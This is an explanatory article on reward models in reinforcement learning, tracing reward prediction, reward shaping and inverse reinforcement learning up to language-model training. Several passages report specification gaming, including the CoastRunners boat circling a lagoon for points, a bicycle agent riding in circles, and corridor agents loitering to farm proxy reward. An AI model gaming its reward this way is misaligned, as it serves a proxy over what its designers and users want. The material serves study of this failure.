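# Reward models as stand-ins for environment reward: their origins in reinforcement learning and their move into language-model training

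## What a reward is, and what can stand in for it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. In the textbook setting, the reward is part of the task, like the score in a game. A reward model is a function learned from data that supplies the number instead. Engineers use one when the real reward is expensive to obtain, when it will be unavailable once the system is in use, or when nobody knows how to write it down. Developers of chat assistants face the last problem, because no formula gives the quality of an answer. They usually train a reward model on many people's choices between pairs of texts, then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human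 Feedback*.

### Agent, environment and return

The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it that responds to its actions is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

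Researchers draw the line between agent and environment where the agent's control ends, which is rarely where its body ends. A robot's motors and sensors, for example, count as part of the environment. The computation of the reward does too, even if it runs on the same chip as the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and at each step may move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. It receives a reward of 1 on entering cell 5, where the episode ends, and 0 for everything else. The agent should maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. The direct route takes four steps and the first three rewards are 0, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. An agent that stays in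 place for one step along the way gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and an agent that never leaves cell 1 gets 0.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite even when the steps never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also gives a higher return to an agent that reaches the reward sooner. Without it, an agent that wanders for a thousand steps before reaching cell 5 earns the same return of 1 as an agent that walks straight there, and a designer who wanted speed would have to add a penalty for each step.

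Written as a formula, the objective is to find the policy π with the highest

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the policy and in the environment.

### Reward function, value function, reward model

The reward function r is part of the problem's definition, so it stays the same however the agent behaves. In the corridor, r is 1 for the move from cell 4 to cell 5 and 0 for every other move.

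A *value function* is part of a solution, and gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a particular policy. For the policy of walking straight ahead, the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each equals the reward of the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and many learning algorithms use it to compute values. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to go forward or stay put, the values fall to about 0.50, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91, even though the reward function is the same.

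Confusing reward with value can ruin a task. Suppose a designer notices that the first list of values rises towards the exit and uses it as the reward, so that after every step the agent receives the value of the cell it stands in. An agent in cell 4 then receives 1 per step for ever, a discounted total of 10, so the best policy is to stand next to the exit and never go through it. Similarly, capturing pieces in chess is usually a sign of a good position, but an agent rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

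A *reward model* is an estimate of the reward function. It takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, so a learning algorithm can use it in the formula for J without any other change. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that the reward in the standard setting is a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. Using a reward model gives the designer more flexibility and control over the result, but makes the system more complicated.

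Replacing the environment's reward with a reward model also changes what the agent maximises. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines reward models as proxies of the desired objectives. A *proxy reward* is any reward, handwritten or learned, that training optimises in place of what people really want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the distinction. The true reward r\* expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation r̂. The paper assumes that, given r\*, r̂ is statistically independent of the environment. This means that whatever produced the proxy had information about what the designer wants, but no further information about how this particular environment works or where in it the approximation might do damage.

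### What the model is an estimate of

An estimate can be wrong only relative to something, and reward models differ a good deal in what that something is.

In the simplest case, the reward exists and someone can measure it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) deals with agents that pursue several objectives and need the reward signal even after training, when it may no longer be available. The paper proposes learning a reward model during training from recorded steps, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the rewards. This is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. If the model predicts 0.8 for entering cell 5 and the measured reward is 1, its error is 0.2. Anyone can check for such errors by setting aside some recorded steps and comparing the model's predictions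 with the measured rewards. However, this check covers only the situations in the record, and even a small error can change the behavior of a policy that collects the mistaken reward repeatedly.

The same paper notes that most earlier work on reward models addressed a harder problem, inferring the reward from demonstrations or preferences with no true reward to learn from, even during training.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations. An observer watches someone act, assumes that the actor is pursuing a reward, and works out which reward would make the behaviour sensible. Suppose the observer sees an agent walk straight down a corridor from cell 1 to the exit in cell 5. A reward of 1 at the exit explains the walk, but so does a penalty of 1 for every step until the episode ends, since the direct route takes the fewest steps. Watching the agent in this corridor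 for longer won't show which is right. But if a door is added to cell 2 that ends the episode without reward, an agent seeking the reward in cell 5 walks past it, while an agent penalised for each step leaves through it. An inferred reward can thus fit all the data and still be wrong in a different environment. The inference fails more fundamentally if the actor was following a habit or making a mistake, and no steady reward lay behind the behaviour. Because the reward can't be observed directly, the observer can only test whether the inferred reward predicts further behaviour.

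Human judgement is a different kind of target because it can't be checked against an independent measure. People can usually say which of two letters of condolence is kinder, for example, but no instrument measures kindness. A reward model can learn from many such answers, commonly through the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. Lambert and colleagues stress how different this is from control engineering, where the optimisation methods were developed. In that setting, a state and an action determine a reward, and most reward functions imply some explicit best behaviour. Human preferences change with experience, and a model of them implies no such optimum. Lambert and colleagues therefore treat the reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate representation of human values.

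In this third setting, a reward model can be wrong in two ways. It may fail to match fresh judgements from the same people, which a set of held-out comparisons will reveal. It may also match their judgements perfectly where the people themselves were mistaken, say because they preferred a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Held-out comparisons cannot reveal this second error because they contain it too. People also disagree with one another, so some of the mismatch between model and judge is not due to model error. A reward model can be checked directly against what it stands in for only where a measured reward exists. The other two uses, which are the ones that matter for language models, must rely on indirect evidence.

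### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the hypothesis matters because, combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, it implies that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

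Practical results give the reward hypothesis some support. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and agents to escape from mazes by giving a reward of −1 for each step. In chess, rewards of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw are enough.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the usual kind of reward cannot express whole families of natural goals. (A shorter statement of the case is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*.) The usual reward is a single number that is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. They concede that for any one fixed, deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal. But training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so they think a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, which no Markovian reward can do for most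 of the goals they examine.

Caution is the easiest of these to follow. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises expected return must choose the gamble, because its average is 5.5. Counting large totals for less, for instance by taking square roots, would reverse the ranking, making the reliable policy worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the agent receives its reward step by step, and how much a step adds to the square root of the total depends on how much came before: the first unit adds 1, the second only 0.41. A Markovian reward depends only on the present state and action, so it cannot take the earlier total into account. Skalse and Abate prove that no such transformation of the return, beyond rescaling and shifting it, can be written as a Markovian reward.

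They find a similar problem with tasks that have several objectives. A single reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them, so it can't express a rule such as "judge each policy by its worst result on any objective". They also find a problem with goals about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the start, whether or not it ever does.

Bowling and colleagues supply the materials for a reply. They take a goal to be a preference between possible histories of the agent, or between lotteries over such histories, and they prove that a Markovian reward with a suitable discount can express the preference if and only if it obeys five axioms. The first four are the classical conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set for rational choice under risk:

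- *Completeness*: any two options compare as better, worse or equal.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between apple and chocolate to the same toss between banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: for an option that lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.

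The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Goals that obey the first four axioms always have a reward of some kind. One such reward is the change, at each step, in the utility of the agent's whole history so far. The fifth axiom allows the reward not to depend on the past. The example of the cautious agent therefore loses much of its force, because adding a running total to the state allows a reward of 1 for the first unit and 0.41 for the second. Bowling and colleagues recommend this kind of fix for a related example, in which an agent that dislikes variance has to remember an earlier payment to offset it.

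Some multi-objective goals violate the older axioms. For example, a taxi firm might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use below a limit. It would prefer a low-energy plan to a more profitable one that exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the firm follows its chosen plan or keeps its taxis in the garage for the night, both options stay under the limit on average, and the firm prefers the more profitable one. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. That conclusion may seem a little convenient, since many real instructions set limits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says only that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

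The dispute also bears on a stronger claim by David Silver and colleagues, that reward is enough to account for intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their claim that a single number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. By the results above, a single number can represent weighted combinations, and it can represent aversion to risk if the state includes enough memory.

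For reward models, the axioms matter more than the verdict on the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent receives the reward. The designer may express those preferences in several ways, including demonstrations and rankings. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) advise researchers to keep the hypothesis but to know what they give up each time they write down a reward. Their main example is completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, but a reward function compares them anyway. A reward model likewise ranks two texts even when the people judging them had no real preference and picked one because the form required it. If a group of judges prefers text A to B, B to C, and C to A, any set of scores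 will misorder at least one of the pairs, however many judgements the developers collect.

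## Predicting and rewriting the environment's own reward, 1990 to 2020

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can practise without acting. To learn from this practice, it must predict the reward of each imagined step as well as the next state. It therefore needs a reward model even when the environment supplies a good reward, and the measured rewards are the correct targets for training that model.

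### Dyna

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented an early design of this kind in 1990 under the name Dyna. A Dyna agent alternates between the real environment and a learned *world model*, which takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. One round of the variant called Dyna-Q runs as follows:

1. In the current state x, the agent picks an action a.
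2. It carries out a and observes the next state y and the reward r.
3. It records in the world model that a in x leads to y and r.
4. It updates its estimate of how good a is in x.
5. It picks another state and action, looks up the result in the world model, and makes the same kind of update as if the step had just happened. It repeats this k times.

The estimate is a number Q(x, a), the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as it can afterwards. Real and rehearsed steps use the same rule:

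Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ · (highest Q available in y) − Q(x, a) ]

where β sets how far a single step moves the estimate.

Rehearsal saves the agent three walks through the five-cell corridor. With β = 1, its first arrival in cell 5 raises to 1 the estimate for going forward from cell 4 and leaves the others at 0. Without rehearsal, the agent needs a second walk to raise the estimate for cell 3 to 0.9, a third to raise cell 2's to 0.81, and a fourth to raise cell 1's to 0.729. With rehearsal, it can make all three updates before its second walk by replaying the steps from cells 3, 2 and 1, in that order, in its world model.

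Sutton tested a closely related variant in a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. By the middle of its second trip, the agent had learned only the last step without rehearsal, but had worked out directions for much of the maze when it rehearsed 100 steps for every real one. With that much rehearsal, it generally followed the shortest route by its fourth trip.

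He allowed for errors in the world model. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, his paper of the following year, describes planning with world models that are often wrong. In one of the 1990 experiments, he closed the short route through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 steps, while the variant from the first maze earned almost no more reward. In another experiment, he left the long route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one agent found it, a Dyna-Q agent with a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time.

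The shortcut was harder to discover than the blockage because an agent avoids places where its predictions are too low, so it doesn't find the evidence that would correct them. When a prediction is too high, the agent goes to the place and can learn from experience that it was wrong.

The agent with the bonus earned slightly less reward before the shortcut opened, because it kept retrying actions it had already estimated to be poor. It was also no longer maximising the environment's reward alone. Later researchers developed many such bonuses. Yu and colleagues describe some for rarely visited states and others for states whose consequences the agent predicts badly. Designers commonly combine these bonuses with the task's own reward in a weighted sum.

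### MuZero and the Dreamer agents

Sutton's agents kept their world models in tables, which works for a maze of 54 cells but not for a video game that the agent sees as pixels. Later agents use neural networks instead.

DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. One network compresses what the agent observes into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each move, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. To choose a move, MuZero searches through many imagined sequences of moves, adding the predicted rewards along each one to the predicted value at its end.

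MuZero is trained to predict the rewards that the game gave, but its hidden state does not have to contain enough detail to redraw the screen. The reward predictor matters a great deal in Atari games, where points arrive throughout play. In chess and Go, the result comes only at the end, so MuZero relies on its value prediction instead.

The first Dreamer agent, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2020, trains its policy entirely on imagined trajectories, which a learned model generates. An online tutorial titled *Dyna* lists it among Dyna's successors. The agent first acts in the environment and fits the model, including a reward predictor, to the recorded images, actions and rewards. It then uses the model to generate 15-step sequences from recorded situations, and improves its policy using the predicted rewards plus a predicted value for everything after the fifteenth step. Finally,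 it acts again and uses the new recordings to correct the model.

This line of work continued in 2025, when *Nature* published DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, released the same year, collected diamonds without interacting with the game during training. Hafner and colleagues fitted its world model and reward predictor to recordings of human play, then improved the policy inside the world model. Language models can now similarly serve as simulated environments for text tasks. Under the 2026 proposal for agents with several objectives, the agents would rely on predicted rewards even after training.

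### How errors in predicted reward add up

Suppose that a world model is right about every next state and that its predicted reward r̂ is never wrong by more than ε, whatever the state and action. A policy's predicted return can then be off by ε at the first step, by γε at the second, by γ²ε at the third, and so on. The total error in its value is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

This bound is ten times the single-step error when γ is 0.9, and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted return can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

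In the corridor, suppose the model is correct except that it predicts a reward of 0.1 for each step that ends in cell 2. It predicts a return of 0.1 + 0.729 = 0.829 for walking from cell 1 to the goal, and 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0 for moving to cell 2 and staying there. So the agent stays in cell 2, where its true return is 0. The predicted value of staying is wrong by 1.0, the largest error the bound allows. Any reward error above 0.081 would also keep the agent in cell 2, and with γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 is enough.

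The bound holds only if the error is small everywhere, but developers can measure the error only on the steps they have recorded. Suppose that 10 steps out of a record of 1,000 ended in cell 2. The average error on the record is then 0.001, for which the formula gives 0.01, but the true error in the value of staying is a hundred times larger. The average weights each cell by how often the old behaviour visited it, while the new policy spends all its time in the one cell where the model is wrong. Cells that never appear in the record add nothing to the average, however wrong the model's predictions for them are. The agent's search for policies with a high predicted return can lead it to cells where the model is wrong, because overestimated rewards raise the predicted return.

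A Dyna agent would stand in cell 2, receive 0 a few times, and correct its model. An agent that learns only from old recordings would stay there permanently. Dreamer 4's training includes a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, which helps keep the policy near situations where the reward predictor had data.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers may also deliberately replace a true reward because it comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. An agent that moves at random through a large maze may take thousands of steps before it reaches the exit and receives its first reward.

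Agents can learn some tasks from a sparse signal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with only a punishment for falling over as feedback. At each moment, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how that tilt was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

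Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then worked on the harder problem of balancing and riding to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

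Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with four places in a row, with a goal at the end. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, going forward gives 2 and going back still gives −1. A round trip between two neighbouring places then gives 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 at the goal.

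### Which bonuses are safe

Adding rewards to make learning easier is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the task unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each step from s to s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount if it returns. If the four places in Klassen's example have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward step still gains an extra 3, but a backward step now loses an extra 3. A round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added the extra reward.

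The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. One short proof adds up the extra rewards along a path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the others cancel. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0 so that no final term remains. The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the order of the policies stays the same. Klassen's slides show the same result using the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping the terms gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Because the result holds for every policy, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

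The designer who rewarded an agent with the value of the cell it stood in taught it to wait next to the exit. The theorem offers a fix, which is to use those values (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1) as potentials, with 0 for the exit. Waiting in cell 4 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 per step. Walking from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, as does every other correct step, including the last, where the reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. Every wrong step earns less than 0, so the agent can find its way by looking one step ahead.

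Even a rough guess at the values helps, and a designer who knew them exactly would not need the agent to learn. Ng and colleagues tested such a guess in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. The agents learned faster with this potential, and also with half of it. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with its Q-values set to the potentials. Safe shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the value function.

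Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. These results give little assurance to someone using a learned reward, since there is no reason to expect a model's errors to take the form of a difference in potential.

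Even a small unsafe bonus can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, which has reward 0 and is hard to leave. It must then pass through an intermediate state with reward −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the waiting state. If the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full trip takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

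Now suppose the designer's reward gives 1 for the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there earns 1 per step, while repeated trips to the goal earn about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small share of value into the reward leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely visit the truly rewarding states but can easily remain in a state with negative true reward on the way to them.

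### A reward chosen to suit the learner

Shaping theory looks for changes that preserve the optimal policy, but a real agent may be unable to find that policy. From 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied which reward a designer should give to an agent with limited abilities. They separated the designer's own measure of success, which they called fitness by analogy with evolution, from the reward that guides the agent. The *optimal reward* is the reward that leads to the highest expected fitness when this particular agent learns from it:

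r\* = the r that maximises E[ fitness of the agent's history when it learns from r ]

The designer can search for it by giving copies of the agent different rewards, letting them learn, and comparing their fitness.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its fitness is the number of steps at which it is not hungry, regardless of thirst. Yet agents did best with rewards that also penalised thirst, because drinking makes eating possible and a learner with a short life has little time to discover the connection. An agent with unlimited ability to plan would gain nothing from the thirst penalty, since it could work out when to drink.

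The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and an improvement in the agent can turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. Suppose a designer gives rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for steps that end in cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor, and 1 for entering cell 5. An agent that considers only its next reward moves to the next cell each time, because the reward there is higher, and reaches the exit. An agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.9 never leaves, because staying in cell 4 earns 0.8 per step, a discounted total of 8, while leaving earns only 1. The designer would not have found this problem by testing the weaker agent.

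### When the game's own score is the proxy

The bicycle's designers added a bonus to a task whose goal they could specify. OpenAI's use of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is a famous example of a different mistake. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games because they expected the score to reflect success in the race.

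The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That fits the game's design if its makers placed the targets to guide players around the course. But by Clark and Amodei's account, OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, and the score contained no reward for finishing. The shaping theorem could not have prevented the failure, because a safe bonus only preserves the optimal policy for a reward that is already there. In textbook terms, the agent did well, because it maximised the reward that its environment supplied. That reward was itself a proxy for what the researchers wanted, so an agent trained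 on even a perfect prediction of it would have steered the boat into the lagoon.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or people could judge its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them. They warned that a reward inferred this way could be wrong in a new setting. If most racing games penalize driving off the road only lightly, for example, an agent might conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

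### Inverse reward design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, which keeps the written reward but changes how the agent interprets it. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments but weak evidence about anything that does not occur in them. *Inverse reward design* infers the intended reward from the written one and the environment the designer wrote it for.

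In one example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has not thought of lava, so her reward leaves it out, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into lava.

The method starts from a model of the designer. If the intended reward is r\* and the development environment is M, the designer writes the proxy r̂ with a probability that increases with how well r̂ works there:

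P(r̂ | r\*, M) ∝ exp( β × the return, measured by r\*, of the behaviour that r̂ produces in M )

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β in this formula measures how reliably the designer picks a reward that works. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around and gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(r\* | r̂, M) ∝ P(r̂ | r\*, M) × P(r\*)

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 90% probability to lava being harmless and a 10% probability to lava carrying a penalty of 100. Alice's development maps have no lava, so her written reward works equally well on them in either case, and the probabilities don't change. On a new map, a route across lava saves four steps, each with a penalty of 1. Alice's written reward favours this shortcut if the robot takes it literally. But the robot goes around, because crossing saves 4 and has an expected penalty of 10.

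Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their agent even more cautious by having it sample plausible intended rewards and pick the plan with the best worst-case result across the sample. In simulated grid worlds, these agents entered lava much less often than agents that followed the written reward literally.

This caution works only if the agent can tell that lava is something new. If its sensors or features make lava look like dirt, the inference produces no uncertainty about lava. Planning for the worst case can also make an agent avoid harmless novelties, such as a flower bed missing from the development maps. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must consider how other rewards the designer might have written would have worked in the development environment.

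Inverse reward design also relies on the designer having chosen a reward that works in the environment where it was developed. The CoastRunners boat went wrong in the same game whose score OpenAI had chosen as its reward. An agent using inverse reward design would have taken that choice as evidence that the researchers wanted the boat to circle in the lagoon.

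## Inferring a reward from behaviour, from 1964 onwards

Inverse reward design requires a reward that a designer has already written. For many tasks nobody has written one, but someone can do the task well. A taxi driver may be unable to say how she weighs tolls against left turns, yet her routes depend on those weights. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain such behaviour.

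### From Kalman's question to a condition on rewards

Control engineers usually choose a cost function and compute the control rule that minimises it. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman studied the reverse problem of finding the cost functions for which a given control rule is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control input and quadratic cost functions.

Suppose a controller pushes a deviation x back towards zero at speed u = −2x. This rule minimises the total over time of 4x² + u², but also of 8x² + 2u² and every other positive multiple, so we can infer from it only the ratio between the costs of deviation and effort. Kalman also found that some workable rules minimise no cost of this kind. Researchers working for NASA soon applied his question to people operating controls by hand, assuming that such people try to optimise something.

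Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate his definition: the observer must determine the reward an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour in varied circumstances, records of what it senses, and a model of the environment. Solving the problem can help scientists explain animal behaviour, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention bee foraging and birdsong. It can also help in teaching machines, because a program that has inferred a driver's goal can plan a detour when a road closes, which a program that only copies her turns cannot do.

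Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their simplest case, the observer knows the expert's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. The expert's policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

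- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- P₁ and Pₐ are tables of probabilities for action 1 and action a. Each row stands for a present state and each column for a possible next state.
- I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹ turns the list of rewards into a list of values, the return from each state if the expert carries on with action 1.
- P₁ − Pₐ takes the expected value of the next state after action 1 and subtracts the expected value after action a.

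The inequality must hold in every row, so no single departure from the expert's policy can lead to better states. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the inequality from the Bellman equation. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters.

In an example with two rooms, A and B, a person always goes to B and stays there. The value of B is R(B)/(1 − γ), and the value of A is R(A) plus γ times the value of B. The value of B minus the value of A is R(B) − R(A), so the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do 0 and 100, −5 and −4, or 0 and 0. If R = 0 everywhere, the left side of the inequality is 0 in any environment, and every policy is optimal because all policies earn the same total reward.

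Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the solutions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* summarises. One rule favours rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin, within a limit on the size of the rewards. The other favours small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the best solution efficiently. But these rules reflect the observer's preferences. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule gives 1 to room B and −1 to room A, although the person may like B only slightly better.

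### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided much of this problem in 2004. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. A policy's return is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are.

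Suppose, leaving out discounting, that a driver averages 6 miles and 2 left turns per trip. If the penalty is 1 per mile and 3 per turn, her average penalty per trip is 12. If these weights are instead 2 and 1, it is 14. A program that also averages 6 miles and 2 turns gets the same penalty as she does in both cases, so it can match her performance without being given her weights. If the program's vector of averages is within a distance ε of hers, and the weight vector w has length at most 1, their average penalties, and therefore their returns, differ by at most ε.

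The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated highway with short demonstrations of several driving styles. One demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned to do the same.

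Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the features include everything the expert cares about, and only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The reward weights from the last round may be quite unlike the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies can have the same feature totals, and that matching an imperfect demonstrator may require mixing several policies. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among the mixtures.

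### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, writing in 2007, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. They assumed that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes errs:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp( α Q\*(s, a; R) )

Here Q\* is the Q-value of action a in state s when the reward is R, and α measures how reliable the expert is. Bayes' rule combines this formula with a *prior*, the probability of each reward before any observation.

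Suppose two rewards are equally likely at first. Under the first, going left is better than going right by 2; under the second, the directions are equally good. With α = 1, an expert with the first reward goes left 88% of the time. After five left turns, the observer gives the first reward a probability of 94%. A right turn then lowers it to 80%, whereas a method that assumes a perfect expert would rule out the first reward.

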